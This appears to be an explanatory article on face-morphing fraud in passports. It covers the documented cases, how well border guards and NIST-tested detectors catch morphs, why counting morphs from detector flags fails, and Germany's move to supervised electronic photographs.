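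Ngan and Grother (2025) call this a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on morph detection. The government made the booklet and the chip, and the name and date of birth belong to a real citizen. An inspector who looks for signs of forgery will find none, because only the photograph is false. The wanted man can travel under the accomplice's name, and a police database search for that name will find nothing against him.

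### The recorded cases

In *Morphing Attack Detection* (2023), the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch describes a demonstration by German activists in September 2018. They blended a photograph of one of their members with one of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and used the result to get an authentic German passport. This is direct evidence that a passport office could accept a morph, but little evidence of how often criminals try to use one.

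Busch also cites a September 2021 report by Slovenian police, who had found more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in 12 months. Albanian citizens were buying Slovenian passports along with a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Each photograph combined the faces of the Albanian traveler and the Slovenian who owned the passport, according to Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*.

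Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry later said the travelers had paid €15,000 to €30,000 and were seeking refugee status in Canada. The scheme seems to have begun in 2020, when officials caught several passengers on the same flight. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) reports that the passengers had already passed through automated gates and that a Polish border guard caught one of them. These cases are better evidence of a practical threat than the activists' passport, because the morphs fooled automated gates that were in use.

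The most widely repeated figure is less reliable. Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have found over 1,000 passports with morphed photographs, and Busch lists "1000+ reported cases" without a location. *Improving Detection of Manipulated Passport Photos* (Schwarz, Schwarz and Creutzburg, 2021) instead gives at least 1,000 cases over five years in Germany alone, and attributes the number to a survey of experts at a conference of security printers. Both figures could be true, but they may be versions of the same estimate.

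In June 2026, the German government told parliament that it had no specific data on morphing in German identity documents, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026). Police record suspected manipulated photographs under document forgery, a category with 87,969 cases in 2025.

### Why half the agencies had found none

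The European research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border authorities and police. About half had never found a morph, and the rest had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. That is at most about 50 morphs in total, which seems hard to reconcile with 40 cases at one airport and 1,000 across Europe.

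All three can be true if a few agencies find most of the cases. In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies that found 1,000 morphs between them, two agencies on a smuggling route might have found 450 each, 50 others two each, and 48 none. A random sample of 20 agencies would have a 64% chance of missing both busy ones. In that case, about half the sampled agencies would typically have found no cases and the rest two each, much like the results of the iMARS survey.

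A poll at a 2020 NIST conference also suggests that cases are concentrated. 61% of respondents said their country or organization had detected between one and ten morphs in five years, while 15% said more than 500, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem* (2020). In a later poll, ten of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 cases in 2024. That means over 2,000 cases if none overlap, but perhaps only a little over 200 if the ten worked for the same agency or shared reports.

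An agency may also have found no morphing cases because it had no way of detecting them. According to the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's *Mit „Morphing“ und auf andere Weise ge- und verfälschte Personaldokumente* (2020), police and registration offices in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt knew of no morphing cases, but neither recorded morphing as a separate category. In the iMARS survey, people rather than software had found most of the known cases, and people are not very good at spotting morphed photographs.

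### What border guards can see

In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested government employees from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport officers and forensic examiners. They made morphs by blending photographs of two people who resembled each other, then retouched the results, and printed and scanned some of them. In the main test, 469 of these employees and 103 people without relevant experience saw a suspect photograph beside one taken at an automated border gate and had to decide whether the suspect photograph was a morph.

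The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026) reports that border guards were right 64.7% of the time and face-comparison experts 72.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Senior document examiners did about eight percentage points better than junior ones, and practice during the test helped only slightly. In a separate test, 410 employees who saw only the suspect photograph were less accurate. Four detection algorithms that Godage and colleagues tried on the same images did better than the human observers.

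Detecting morphs could be either harder or easier for a guard than for the participants in the test. About half the photographs in the main test were morphs, and participants knew to look for them. If a guard were equally accurate on morphs and genuine photographs, an accuracy of 64.7% would mean wrongly suspecting about 35% of honest travelers. No airport could work that way, so guards must give travelers the benefit of the doubt much more often than that, and they presumably miss more morphs. But a guard can also question a traveler and notice an odd itinerary, which the participants could not do.

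Telling people about morphing doesn't seem to help them much in detecting it. In a study by the psychologist David Robertson, members of the public who had not heard of morphing accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended photographs as photographs of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them improved this rate by only 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Robertson suggests choosing guards with a natural talent for comparing unfamiliar faces.

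### Detectors that see one photograph or two

Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photograph, as a passport office might when someone applies for the first time. They look for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture. Some also examine the faint noise pattern every camera leaves in its pictures, because a morph mixes the patterns of two cameras. Printing and scanning the photograph can hide many of these traces.

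Differential detectors also use a photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. Many extract a template from each photograph and train a classifier on how the two differ. Another approach, demorphing, tries to subtract the live traveler's face from the passport photograph. The remaining face should still look like the traveler if the passport photograph is genuine, and like the accomplice if it is a morph.

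In its August 2025 announcement of the guidance, NIST said that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs with a false positive rate of 1% if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs made with unfamiliar software, their detection rate could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of morphs across different kinds of software.

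An attacker chooses the software, so the lower figures are the better guide to security.

Differential detectors have improved quickly. In 2019 and 2021, every detector that NIST tested missed nearly all of 323 carefully made morphs at a false positive rate of 1%. By November 2022, the best one missed 36%. In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST said that a leading differential detector missed about 28% of morphs at the same false positive rate. Ngan said the best systems were very close to being useful in practice and suggested running them in the background, so that officials could investigate flagged cases later without stopping travelers.

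A false positive rate of 1% is still high for an airport. When Ngan and colleagues lowered it to 0.1% in 2022, the best differential detector missed every morph in the harder sets. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, which reports the results of its ongoing evaluation, now summarizes performance at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

When someone renews a passport, the passport office can also search its database of earlier applicants for faces that match the new photograph. A genuine photograph should strongly match the applicant's old ones, while a morph should match them less well and may also match photographs of the other person blended into it. In NIST's 2022 tests, this method was promising for renewals but ineffective for people who were not yet in the database.

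### False alarms among a million applications

Suppose a passport office receives 1,000,000 applications, of which 100 contain morphs. Its detector catches 90% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Morphs (100)** | 90 | 10 |
| **Genuine photographs (999,900)** | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The office has 10,089 flags to investigate, or about 40 every working day, and only one in 112 is a morph. Ngan and Grother recommend setting the threshold so that staff can handle the daily number of false alarms.

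Investigating a flagged photograph can be slow. Staff can look for retouching, check the image file for traces of editing software, and compare the photograph with the applicant's earlier ones. If they are still unsure, they can ask the applicant to come in for a new photograph.

### Estimating prevalence from the flags

It might seem that the office could skip the investigations if it only wanted to know how common morphs are. It knows how many photographs the detector flagged, so it could subtract the expected false alarms. If *N* is the number of applications, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

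estimated morphs = (flags − *N* × *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

The numerator is the number of flags beyond what *N* genuine photographs would produce. The denominator is the probability that the detector flags a morph minus the probability that it flags a genuine photograph. With the correct rates, the formula gives the correct answer of (10,089 − 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 100.

The office has to measure the false positive rate, though, and a tiny error ruins the estimate.

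| False positive rate the office assumes | Flags beyond those expected | Estimated morphs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1,089 | 1,222 |
| 1.0% (correct) | 89 | 100 |
| 1.1% | −911 | −1,025 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in one direction makes the estimate about twelve times too high, and the same error in the other direction makes it negative. Such an error could easily arise if the office tested its detector on newer photographs or used a different scanner.

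A larger test would help only up to a point. NIST used 1,047,389 genuine photographs in its 2022 tests, enough to measure a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.02 percentage points. That error alone could put the estimated number of morphs off by more than 200 per million applications, twice the number in the example. To estimate the number to within 50 per million, the office would need about 19 million photographs that it knew to be genuine.

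Even if the false-alarm rate were exactly 1%, the number of false alarms would still vary by chance, by about 195 either way between one batch of a million applications and the next. The estimate would therefore range from roughly −120 to 320 morphs, and the office could not rule out that there were no morphs.

Ngan and Grother write that the prevalence of morphs is unknown and hard to quantify without technical means of detecting them. The calculation shows that a detector isn't enough to measure it either, at least while false alarms greatly outnumber morphs. This is a problem for their own guidance, in which an example passport agency and airport have already estimated the prevalence of morphs and choose their settings accordingly. Busch said in 2025 that nobody could say how frequent morphing attacks are.

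If staff investigated every flag, they would not have to subtract one large number from another, but they would still need the detection rate to estimate the total number of morphs. If they confirmed 90 morphs and knew that the detector caught 90%, they could correctly estimate a total of 100. But the detection rate depends on which software the criminals used, so 90 confirmed cases could be consistent with very different totals, as could the imaginary bank's count of caught frauds.

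The investigators also need to make very few mistakes. If they mistook 1% of the 9,999 false alarms for morphs, they would add about 100 false cases to the 90 real ones. Confirming a case can be hard. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince of Australia's Department of Home Affairs describes some visa app photographs that seemed to show different travelers' features blended into the same man's head. Even with this pattern, Prince wrote that "lacking ground truth we cannot be certain".

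### Taking the photograph under supervision

The surest defense is to have an official photograph applicants in person, so that they have no opportunity to submit a morph. Busch lists Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Hungary as countries that were doing this by 2023.

Other countries trust selected photographers to take passport photographs. Ngan (2024), in *Updates on Face Morphing*, gives Finland and France as examples and notes that the United States still accepted photographs from applicants. An American applicant could print a morph and mail it to the passport office, where scanning would remove some of the evidence of morphing.

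Germany combines the two approaches. Since May 2025, it has required electronic photographs. Applicants can have them taken at a government office or by a photographer who sends them through an encrypted cloud service. A transition period for printed photographs ended that July. By June 2026, about 4,950 of 6,500 offices had the government's photo kiosks, and about 40% of photographs came through the cloud service.

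Encryption stops anyone from swapping the picture on its way to the office, but it can't show that the photographer sent an unaltered one. A criminal might bribe a photographer or set up a studio. Ngan and Grother therefore recommend training and vetting photographers, and they consider unsupervised equipment less trustworthy than a camera with an official present. An unattended kiosk also needs liveness detection, since someone could hold up a tablet displaying a morph.

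Green members of the German parliament objected that the government had never established the scale of the problem the new rules were meant to solve. An early estimate put the cost of on-site photography at about €177 million over five years. The objection is fair, and without an earlier count, Germany will not be able to show how much fraud the change prevented. But a reliable count is hard to get, and waiting for one would have been a poor strategy. Supervised photography also works against morphs made with any software and avoids falsely accusing thousands of honest applicants.

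### Passports already in circulation

New rules don't affect existing passports. A ten-year German passport issued with a morphed photograph in April 2025, just before Germany changed its rules, will remain valid until 2035. Border guards also have to accept passports from countries that still let applicants submit photographs, so one country's reform doesn't stop people from using morphed foreign passports at its borders.

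Detection gets harder as these passports age, because a differential detector compares the traveler with the photograph, and ten years of aging also produces differences. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate said at the iMARS workshop that aging makes detection much harder for both people and algorithms.

Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could reduce false alarms by skipping morph detection for passports from countries that supervise photography. Such a gate would also need to check the date of issue, or it would miss morphs in passports issued before the country began supervising photography.

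Fingerprints are a better check where they are available. EU passports store two, and officials usually take them in person, so they belong to the accomplice who applied. The other person in the photograph may pass the facial comparison, but their fingerprints will not match.
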